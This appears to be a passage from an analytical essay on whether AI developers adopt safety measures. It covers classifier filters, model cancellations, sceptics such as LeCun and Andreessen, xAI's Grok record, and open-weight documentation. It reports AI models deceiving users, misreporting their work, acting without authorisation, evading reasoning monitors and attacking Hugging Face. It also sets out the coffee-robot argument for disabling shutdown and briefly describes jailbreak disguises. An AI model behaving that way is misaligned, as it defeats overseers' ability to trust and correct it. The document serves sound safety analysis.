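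A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing overhead in several steps. Attackers had learned to hide a forbidden question in fragments scattered through computer code, or to have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the request nor the reply looked suspicious alone. The team first switched to a single filter that read both together, which caught more of these attacks but needed 50% more compute. They then put a smaller filter in front, which checked every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones to the better filter.

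The largest saving in computation came from replacing the small filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion. The final system runs the probe on every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full filter, then combines the filter's score with the probe's.

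| Version of the filter | Running cost, with the older design at 100 | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

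The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the computing the older filter used, not of the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the original. The percentage would be higher for a developer with a smaller model, because the second filter would need about as much computing while the model needed less.

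Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87 percent suggests. That figure compares the 0.38 percent from 2025 with the 0.05 percent of queries that the new system flagged in a month-long trial on real traffic. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a filter of the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The last step toward a cheaper system raised refusals slightly, although one query in 2,000 is still very few.

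Within a year, Anthropic had made an expensive precaution cheap and more effective, much as Karnofsky hoped. In an estimated 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak (a single trick that unlocks answers to all the test questions). Karnofsky also credits the company's scaling policy, which obliged a busy company to staff and prioritize the work.

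### Whether other companies followed

At least three of Anthropic's competitors use something similar. In 2025, OpenAI began running all traffic for GPT-5's reasoning models through a two-stage filter. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer.

Google DeepMind provides the clearest case of influence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's papers on both generations of classifier and describes Google DeepMind's own probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes worked badly on very long inputs and that training on such inputs would cost over ten times as much, so they designed probes that worked on long inputs without that training. Combining a probe with a language model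 gave fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues offer their experience as a case study for other developers, the sort of sharing Karnofsky has in mind. They caution that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

xAI is again the obvious example of a less careful company. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI trained them partly on synthetic data and used Grok to generate attacks, a method similar to Anthropic's. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but Anthropic built its classifiers to also stop people who disguise their requests.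 On AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with several steps, xAI reports that Grok still broke the rules 30 percent of the time.

Outsiders have trouble telling how good any of these filters are. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post comparing the four companies' safeguards for models released around that time, Anthropic and OpenAI published reasonable plans and decent evidence, while DeepMind disclosed almost nothing. xAI said it had deployed filters but didn't explain what they were or how well they worked, and the post calls its safety claims dubious.

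The low cost of Anthropic's version cannot have persuaded OpenAI and xAI to adopt filters, because both had theirs in place before Anthropic published it in January 2026. OpenAI acted because its own safety policy required safeguards once it decided to treat GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry. This fits Karnofsky's argument about policies and expectations better than his argument about cost. Cost still influenced the designs, since OpenAI and Google both run a fast check on most traffic and save the expensive model for doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost.

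The computing power a filter uses may not be the main obstacle for some developers. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) considers the risk of refusing legitimate biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A company with that view will care more about false refusals than about using 1 percent of its computing power on a filter. It could also install the same filter as Anthropic but set it to block much less, in which case counting the companies with filters would overstate how widely the precaution had been adopted.

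### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI accepted a cost far above 1 percent when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The model deceived more than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

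These were failures of alignment in Christiano's sense, unlike the misuse that filters address. The decision also sacrificed performance. The new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

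The news broke at a bad time for OpenAI, on the day Anthropic launched a new model and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which had led most public rankings when it came out, and it kept the cancelled model's base for further training. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model outscored GPT-6 Astra on several tests of professional work, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price per token 20 percent lower. In Leike's terms, the time-to-deployment tax was about two months.

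Concern about misalignment was probably not OpenAI's only motive for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes the pressure the company was under. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model known to deceive its users would have been risky for any company in that position, even one that cared little about the long-term danger. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who want to know what an agent has done for them.

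It is also unclear how high OpenAI's standard for release was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI seems to have required the new model to be about as well aligned as its last release, with some exceptions, rather than to meet a fixed standard.

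The case does show that competition doesn't force every leading developer to release every model it builds. A company that will delay its flagship for two months over alignment results would presumably also adopt an alignment technique that added 1 percent to its costs, which supports Karnofsky's view of the leading companies. The case is much weaker evidence about careless firms. OpenAI could cancel the release only because it had tested for deception and unauthorised actions, had a standard to compare the results with, and employed people with the authority to act on them. A developer who gave the risk no thought might have released the same model and advertised its persistence as a selling point.

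Industry leaders' public statements that month also fit poorly with Karnofsky's picture of rivals who do not want to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safety measures could keep pace, and Reuters reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed the idea. If they meant it, fear of losing keeps more of the industry from slowing down than Karnofsky believed in 2025, and more developers should be willing to adopt cheaper techniques. But Musk gave up nothing by endorsing the idea, and his endorsement is poor evidence of what his company would do with a finished model that had failed its tests.

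## Why some developers refuse safety work whatever it costs

A developer who would not use even a free alignment technique must have some reason other than cost. They may think the danger is imaginary, or that safety work does more harm than good. A few people would be content for AI to replace humanity, and others have never thought about the matter. The first three views all have public defenders, the best known of whom are scientists and investors rather than the heads of the largest AI companies.

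### Disbelief in the danger

Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher who rejects the idea of an AI catastrophe. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He now chairs his own AI developer, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His opinions about risk therefore affect how at least one well-funded company will build AI.

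LeCun argues in part that intelligence is separate from the desire for power. In an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, he argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse the two, and that intelligence by itself no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do.

Critics reply that a machine could seek power without any such drive, because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it to LeCun in a 2019 online debate, using the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and a person nearby has a small chance, e, of switching the robot off before it succeeds. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − e. If it presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises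 expected reward will therefore press the button however small e is, even with no built-in drive for power.

LeCun answered that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. That may be a good answer about careful developers, but it is a poor one about careless developers, who are the most likely to leave the safeguards out.

LeCun also thinks that engineers will make future systems safe by design. AMI Labs is working on "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions, so that a system can compare plans and choose the best. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, reports that he expects such systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. He compares the problem to aircraft safety, which came from careful engineering and regulation.

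He repeated the comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He argued that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

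Aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could fix the cause before building the next model. If AI also fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, developers can learn the same way. But a system that behaves well until it is powerful would give them no small failures to study. LeCun's opponents fear this case most. The aircraft comparison also assumes that someone makes every manufacturer meet safety standards.

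By October 2026 there had been some small accidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about them in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to confine the agents, were leaky and badly designed, and he blamed them for what happened. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

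If he is right about the cause, better confinement would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, so by Christiano's definition an agent that did so by following its instructions was still badly aligned. Describing the incident as a security failure changes which precaution seems necessary, but does not show that none was needed.

LeCun does not believe AI will cause a catastrophe, but he supports some kinds of safety work. He wants guardrails and secure sandboxes, and in Seoul he noted that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He would presumably adopt a cheap technique that made AMI's systems more reliable. The only techniques he sees little value in are probably those that guard against hidden goals or a takeover, and making them cheaper is unlikely to be enough to persuade him to adopt them.

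### How common disbelief is among researchers

Most AI researchers take the risk more seriously than LeCun does. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. On the main version of the question, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

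These figures don't show whether a given probability of disaster would change anyone's behaviour. Many respondents who gave a 5 percent chance of disaster were working on AI anyway, and most of the sample thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but the same may be true of enthusiasts.

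A smaller survey by Severin Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts what they knew and what they believed. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

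Some disbelief may therefore be closer to carelessness, and a clear explanation might correct it at little expense. The survey can't establish that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who think a worry is silly have little reason to read about it. The survey also covered only 111 people, so the group of least concerned experts was small.

Ignorance doesn't explain everyone. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, has followed the debate for years and still calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. In late September 2026, after the summer's incidents had made catastrophe a mainstream subject, he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the discussion had become very harmful. He attributes the alarm partly to young employees of AI companies who are not really engineers and have never built products for ordinary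 people. Like LeCun, he distrusts both the warnings and the people who give them, so more evidence from the same people may do little to persuade him.

Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and researchers may since have become more worried. Neither survey measured the opinions of company leaders, which matter most here because leaders decide whether to use a technique. Their beliefs may differ from those of the average conference author.

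### Opposition to safety work

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, not only dismissed fears about AI in a 2023 essay on the firm's website but called developing and spreading it a moral obligation. His firm has invested in several AI developers, including xAI, so he also has a financial stake in the technology.

Andreessen's argument that AI will not take over resembles LeCun's. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, but AI has no such history. The reply to both is that a system pursuing some other goal may resist interference without having evolved to survive.

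His moral argument is more distinctive. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claims that growth produces almost everything good and that technology is the only source of growth without a limit. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He therefore argues that slowing AI leads to deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

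The same text lists "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names used for a campaign against technology. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His main historical example is nuclear power. He holds that the precautionary principle, which favours caution when an action might do serious harm, stopped societies from building reactors that would have provided nearly unlimited clean energy. He considers this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

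Caution can kill, so the argument is partly right. If a new drug arrives a year late, people it would have saved die that year, and they are harder to see than the victims of an accident. But the deaths caused by delay have to be weighed against the danger that the delay might reduce. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a month's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16,000.

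The conclusion therefore depends on Andreessen's claim that a takeover is impossible or nearly impossible. Anyone who puts the risk at even a small fraction of the median estimate in the survey by Grace and colleagues should be willing to wait a month for a technique that worked. If a technique causes no delay, no one dies from waiting for it, so the moral argument gives no reason to refuse it.

Low costs could partly address another of Andreessen's complaints. The manifesto lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture as enemies. Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting safety requirements that small competitors can't afford. LeCun shares this worry, and *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that it concerns him more than human extinction does. If the required measure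 added 1 percent to a small company's costs instead of 24 percent, it would be much less useful to established companies for driving that company out of business.

Some of Andreessen's principles even favour alignment. He writes that people will always be the masters of technology and that machines work for us. A model that lies about its work or ignores its user is hardly working for us. A developer who shares his outlook might reject a measure presented as a safety policy but adopt the same measure if it were presented as a way to make agents follow orders. They would be much less likely to adopt one that made a model refuse requests, since the manifesto also lists "speech control" among its enemies. The firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), an episode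 the two had recorded about it.

#### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, is listed first among the manifesto's "patron saints" under his pseudonym, BasedBeffJezos. He helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to speed up technological progress. One of its early texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tries to derive that aim from physics.

Effective accelerationists derive their position from a theory that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more energy and disperse it as heat. In this theory, life does this well, and intelligence does it better because it can find new sources of energy. They see companies, states and markets as larger forms of the same process, so they regard capitalism as a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They want to help this process along instead of slowing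 it down.

The notes then argue against control from above. Regulators have incomplete information about a complex and chaotic system, and their models of it are too simple. A central authority is also fragile, because one corrupt or mistaken person at the top can mislead everyone below. Finally, control makes people and companies more alike. The notes cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which holds that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. A more uniform industry should therefore adapt more slowly.

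This last point supports letting companies experiment with different approaches to safety. A regulator who required one method everywhere might pick the wrong one, and the majority can still be wrong even when the unilateralist's curse applies. But variety improves a population only because the failures die out and the successes survive. If one company's failure could destroy everyone, there would be no successes left. The theorem also describes how quickly fitness rises, and an organism or company can be fit without benefiting anyone else.

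In a comment below the notes, a reader objects to the step from physics to ethics. The reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to feed younger living things. Even if physics favours some outcome, people may still have good reasons to prevent it.

Effective accelerationists could use cheap alignment techniques without contradicting themselves. They object to imposing a technique on companies, but not to companies adopting it because they find it useful. Most of them would presumably decide based on whether it improves the product. However, the movement also has views about what should happen to humanity that are less compatible with using these techniques.

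### Acceptance of being replaced

According to the notes, the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life. Some members, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms to spread beyond the solar system. The notes suggest that fear of this change will one day look as parochial as the belief that the sun goes around the earth.

Richard Sutton has made a better-known case for the same outcome. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for power to pass from humanity to AI but not fear it. He joined Keen Technologies, a startup trying to build general AI, the same year. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial, error and reward.

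In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. Humanity has no government or other body that can make it act with one purpose. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to build superintelligence. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard the new beings as their offspring and take pride in them.

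The first step of Sutton's argument resembles the objection about careless developers, because both assume that no group can hold everyone else back, but Sutton doesn't mind this. Even if succession is certain, it could come in ten years or in a thousand. People's choices might also affect what kind of beings take over, so they still have reason to choose carefully, just as a person who knows they will die has reason to choose their heirs.

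Someone who welcomes succession could therefore want alignment research more than most people do, because a system that took over to pursue something worthless would be a poor successor to humanity. The notes dismiss a version of this problem by saying that "zombie" intelligences, which have no consciousness, will lose out to conscious ones. They offer no evidence that consciousness gives such an advantage, so their argument relies largely on confidence that it does.

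Developers with these views would judge a free technique by its purpose. They might gladly use one that made an AI honest or kept it from wasting its intelligence. They would refuse one meant to keep AI permanently under human control, whatever it cost, because they would see it as harmful. In this narrow sense they are the clearest example of developers whose refusal doesn't depend on cost. They seem to be rare, and few of them run companies that can build the most advanced models.

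### Indifference

Developers who haven't thought about safety rarely write about it, so outsiders have to infer their indifference from conduct, which usually has other possible explanations. A company that publishes no safety tests may never have run any, may have run them and kept the results secret, or may have thought hard about the danger and decided that the tests were useless.

Indifference is a more likely explanation when a company omits a precaution that it knew about, could easily afford and would not have lost customers by using. It is more likely still if the company gives no reason for the omission, then quickly adopts the precaution once somebody makes the omission embarrassing. A disbeliever or an opponent would be more inclined to defend the choice. For instance, hobbyists who strip safeguards from models often explain why.

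Even these signs can mislead, because a company can act as if it is indifferent to safety when few of the people in it are. Managers who care about safety in general may overlook a particular precaution, and staff who worry about it may lack the authority to delay a launch.

### The case of xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI is a useful test because it had plenty of money. It raised $10 billion in debt and equity about a week before it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Disbelief in the danger also explains little, at least at the top, because Musk has long warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

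Despite those warnings, the company released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Only days earlier, the chatbot had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed the omission at launch and thought outside developers would need better evidence before they built products on Grok.

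Researchers at rival companies criticized xAI in unusually blunt terms. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its conduct "completely irresponsible", and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes his complaint that it had released no information about any tests for dangerous capabilities. He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that his concern had nothing to do with competition. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's decision not to publish a safety report reckless.

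xAI's rivals had lapses too. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google took months to publish a safety report after unveiling Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both companies usually published reports for their most advanced models before full release. Barak could not know from outside whether xAI had skipped the tests or only the report.

xAI publicly explained Grok's behaviour but not the missing document. It first blamed the praise of Hitler on faulty instructions in the system prompt, the hidden text that tells a chatbot how to behave. It then described two more problems, which Willison quotes. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree.

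xAI adjusted the prompts to fix these problems and published the details. Few safety measures take less money or effort, and the company acted promptly once the faults had become public. But the change may not have fixed the underlying cause. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, said that a small change of prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If so, xAI had been laxer than its competitors during training, and the new prompts only hid the effects of that.

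xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, and published cards for later models too. Its general safety policy had also been late. Blasting News' *xAI* (2026) reports that the company postponed a promised framework in May 2025 and that outside observers had found it vague and incomplete. xAI eventually produced both documents, which it could have afforded to do from the start. Criticism may have been the reason, but the European Union's rules for makers of general-purpose models also took effect that August and may have mattered as much.

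#### The sexualised images

The scandal of December 2025 and January 2026 was much worse. Users got Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced more than a million sexualised images, including fake pictures of real women and minors, according to a *TechCrunch* report relayed by Liberal.gr. The European Union and the British regulator Ofcom opened formal investigations. California ordered the company to stop, and India issued a formal order.

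In January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked all users there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. He added that Grok refuses illegal requests and that the company fixes the fault when hostile prompts produce something unexpected. His account suggests an accident, but Casper pointed out that the company could simply have decided not to offer the function.

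In February 2026, a former xAI employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The employee said Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Another former employee complained about the company's focus on sexual content. In the week after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, said it would buy xAI, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced that they were leaving. Musk attributed some departures to a reorganisation meant to help the company work faster.

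The former employees are anonymous and may bear grudges, and their account of Musk's motives is second-hand. But it fits the company's later worry that its models would refuse legitimate biological work. A leader who equates safeguards with censorship will, like Andreessen, consider them harmful, even while believing that AI could destroy humanity. Such a person might still support alignment in Christiano's sense, since it makes a model obey instead of refuse.

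Competition and the prospect of lost revenue also had some influence. Staff described xAI as stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and participants in the race experiment described above took more risks when they had fallen behind. Sexual content attracts paying users, so blocking it would have reduced xAI's revenue even though the filter itself was cheap. The missing system card is therefore stronger evidence than the image scandal that xAI neglects safety work whatever it costs, since writing one would have taken a little staff time and perhaps caused a short delay.

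#### Practice at the end of 2026

SpaceX has since absorbed the company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI and still releases models quickly. It launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Grok 4.7 followed about six weeks later, and the headline of Deutscher (2026), *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, mentions safety alongside the new abilities. By then the company had a written safety framework, model cards and filters against biological and chemical weapons, whereas in 2025 it had launched its flagship without publishing any account of the model's safety.

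MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state is suing Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, accusing them of having let Grok make sexual images of real children in the state and of having ignored warnings from staff. If the state proves that they ignored the warnings, xAI was reckless rather than merely careless.

No single reason accounts for xAI's record. Musk does not dismiss the risks of AI, but the company's dislike of restrictions resembles opposition, its late paperwork looks like indifference, and its position behind the leaders gave it a motive to hurry. The timing of its precautions is more informative than these motives. xAI added several after public criticism or official action, and there is no sign that it added any because they had become cheaper. The timing can't prove what caused the changes, but it is a reason to doubt that xAI would have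 refused under every kind of pressure.

### What might change a refusing developer's behaviour

Better evidence is most likely to persuade developers who don't believe in the risk, but it would have to address their own reasons. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and good engineering to prevent failures. A carefully built system that still deceived its makers would be evidence against his view in a way that an escape from a poorly secured sandbox is not. Developers who welcome AI succeeding humanity disagree mostly about values, so the same evidence might not change their minds.

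Public criticism works best on developers who have no firm view about safety work. An indifferent company can give in to critics without admitting that it was wrong, while a committed opponent may gain admirers by refusing. The law can reach all of these developers because it doesn't depend on their agreement, but one that complies only to avoid a fine will probably do only enough to pass inspection. The table entries below are judgements based on the cases above, and a real company may fit several rows.

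| Reason for refusing | Lower price | Better evidence | Reputation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Enough if the technique also makes the product more reliable; otherwise probably not | The best hope, although the incidents of 2026 did not persuade LeCun | Some effect if customers or recruits expect the precaution | Yes, and LeCun's own comparison with aircraft allows for regulation |
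| Opposition | Answers complaints about delay and the burden on small firms, but not dislike of restrictions | Little effect on people who distrust those presenting it | Weak, and criticism may harden their position | Yes, but they are likely to fight the law and comply as little as possible |
| Acceptance of succession | No effect on techniques meant to keep AI under human control | Might help if it showed that a particular system would make a poor successor | Weak | Yes, if someone can check compliance |
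| Indifference | Little effect unless a supplier builds the technique in | Little effect unless someone makes them look at it | Often effective once the omission becomes public | Probably the most dependable remedy |

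## What open-weight developers do about safety

An open-weight developer can't recall copies that other people already hold, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. When a ChatGPT update flattered users, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has had more than three million downloads a month.

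Open-weight developers include some of the companies that critics most often call careless. What they publish about safety mostly supports that criticism, but tests of their models have more mixed results. Neither the publications nor the tests show directly why a developer left something out.

### What the documentation mentions

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues used download figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to identify the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They took the most popular 2025 model from each and searched each model's technical report or model card for five kinds of safeguard: choosing training data for safety, training the model to resist modification, testing what happens when somebody modifies it, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies after release.

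| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Testing the model after modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google (US) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA (US) | A paragraph | No mention |
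| Granite 3.3 | IBM (US) | A dedicated section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research (South Korea) | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group (China) | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai (China) | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten documents mention choosing training data for safety. None mentions training models to resist modification, staged release or tracing. Casper and colleagues also checked several image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes, and found that only the documentation for FLUX and Wan mentions choosing training data for safety.

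Casper and colleagues warn against using their results to score developers, because they recorded how much each developer wrote about a safeguard, not how well it worked, and a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. The count of six may also be too high. Some of the descriptions concern later stages of training, but it is hard for an attacker to restore dangerous knowledge only if the material was removed from the pretraining data. Filtering can also fail when a developer does attempt it, as it apparently did in gpt-oss, even though the model's documentation includes a whole paragraph on the subject.

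Developers' silence about training against modification is not a sign of carelessness, because nobody has a good method for it. Other researchers have broken the best existing defences with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Nine developers reported no tests of modified models, which is harder to excuse. In such a test, the developer tries to remove its own safeguards and train the model to do harm, to learn what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a simple test should be about as cheap. A thorough one would cost far more, because attackers have many methods to choose from and researchers have not agreed on a standard procedure. But any company that can train a popular language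 model can afford the simple test. Some of the nine developers may have run one without reporting it.

### Published safety results in China

The technology research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. It found a published safety result for only 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine models had one by launch, according to The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis counted a result if it concerned a named model and measured something specific, such as harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous abilities. It did not count general assurances that a company had trained or tested a model for safety.

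The 3.6 percent figure probably makes these companies look worse than they are. Each released about 17 models a year on average, so most of the 857 must have been minor versions. Also, a language model from 2021 could do little damage. A company that published a thorough report on its flagship and nothing on ten smaller versions would score 9 percent.

SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. The share of American releases with safety reports might also be low if someone counted every minor release since 2021.

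In the documents that Casper and colleagues read, all five American developers mention choosing data for safety, but only one of the other five does. If chance alone decided which six developers mentioned it, a split this uneven would occur about 5 percent of the time. Ten organisations are too few to settle whether American developers differ from the rest, and one of the four that don't mention it is a university group without a large company's staff. Every American developer except OpenAI mentions the other four safeguards no more than the Chinese developers do.

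SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with published tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and escaping control. This is more worrying than the percentage, and the number of minor versions can't explain it, because it concerns only the most capable models. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch. Late results can warn the users of an open-weight model, but they can't help its developer decide whether to release it.

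Some testing produces no results that outsiders can use. In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute backed by the Chinese state, released evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the results CAICT reports across its tests are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers can't match them to particular models. SemiAnalysis would not have counted an anonymous result, even though someone had tested the model. CAICT's work is also only weak evidence that the developers themselves were careful, since an outside body did the testing.

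### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows overall grades and grades in four of those areas for five companies known for open-weight models, with Anthropic and xAI for comparison.

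| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
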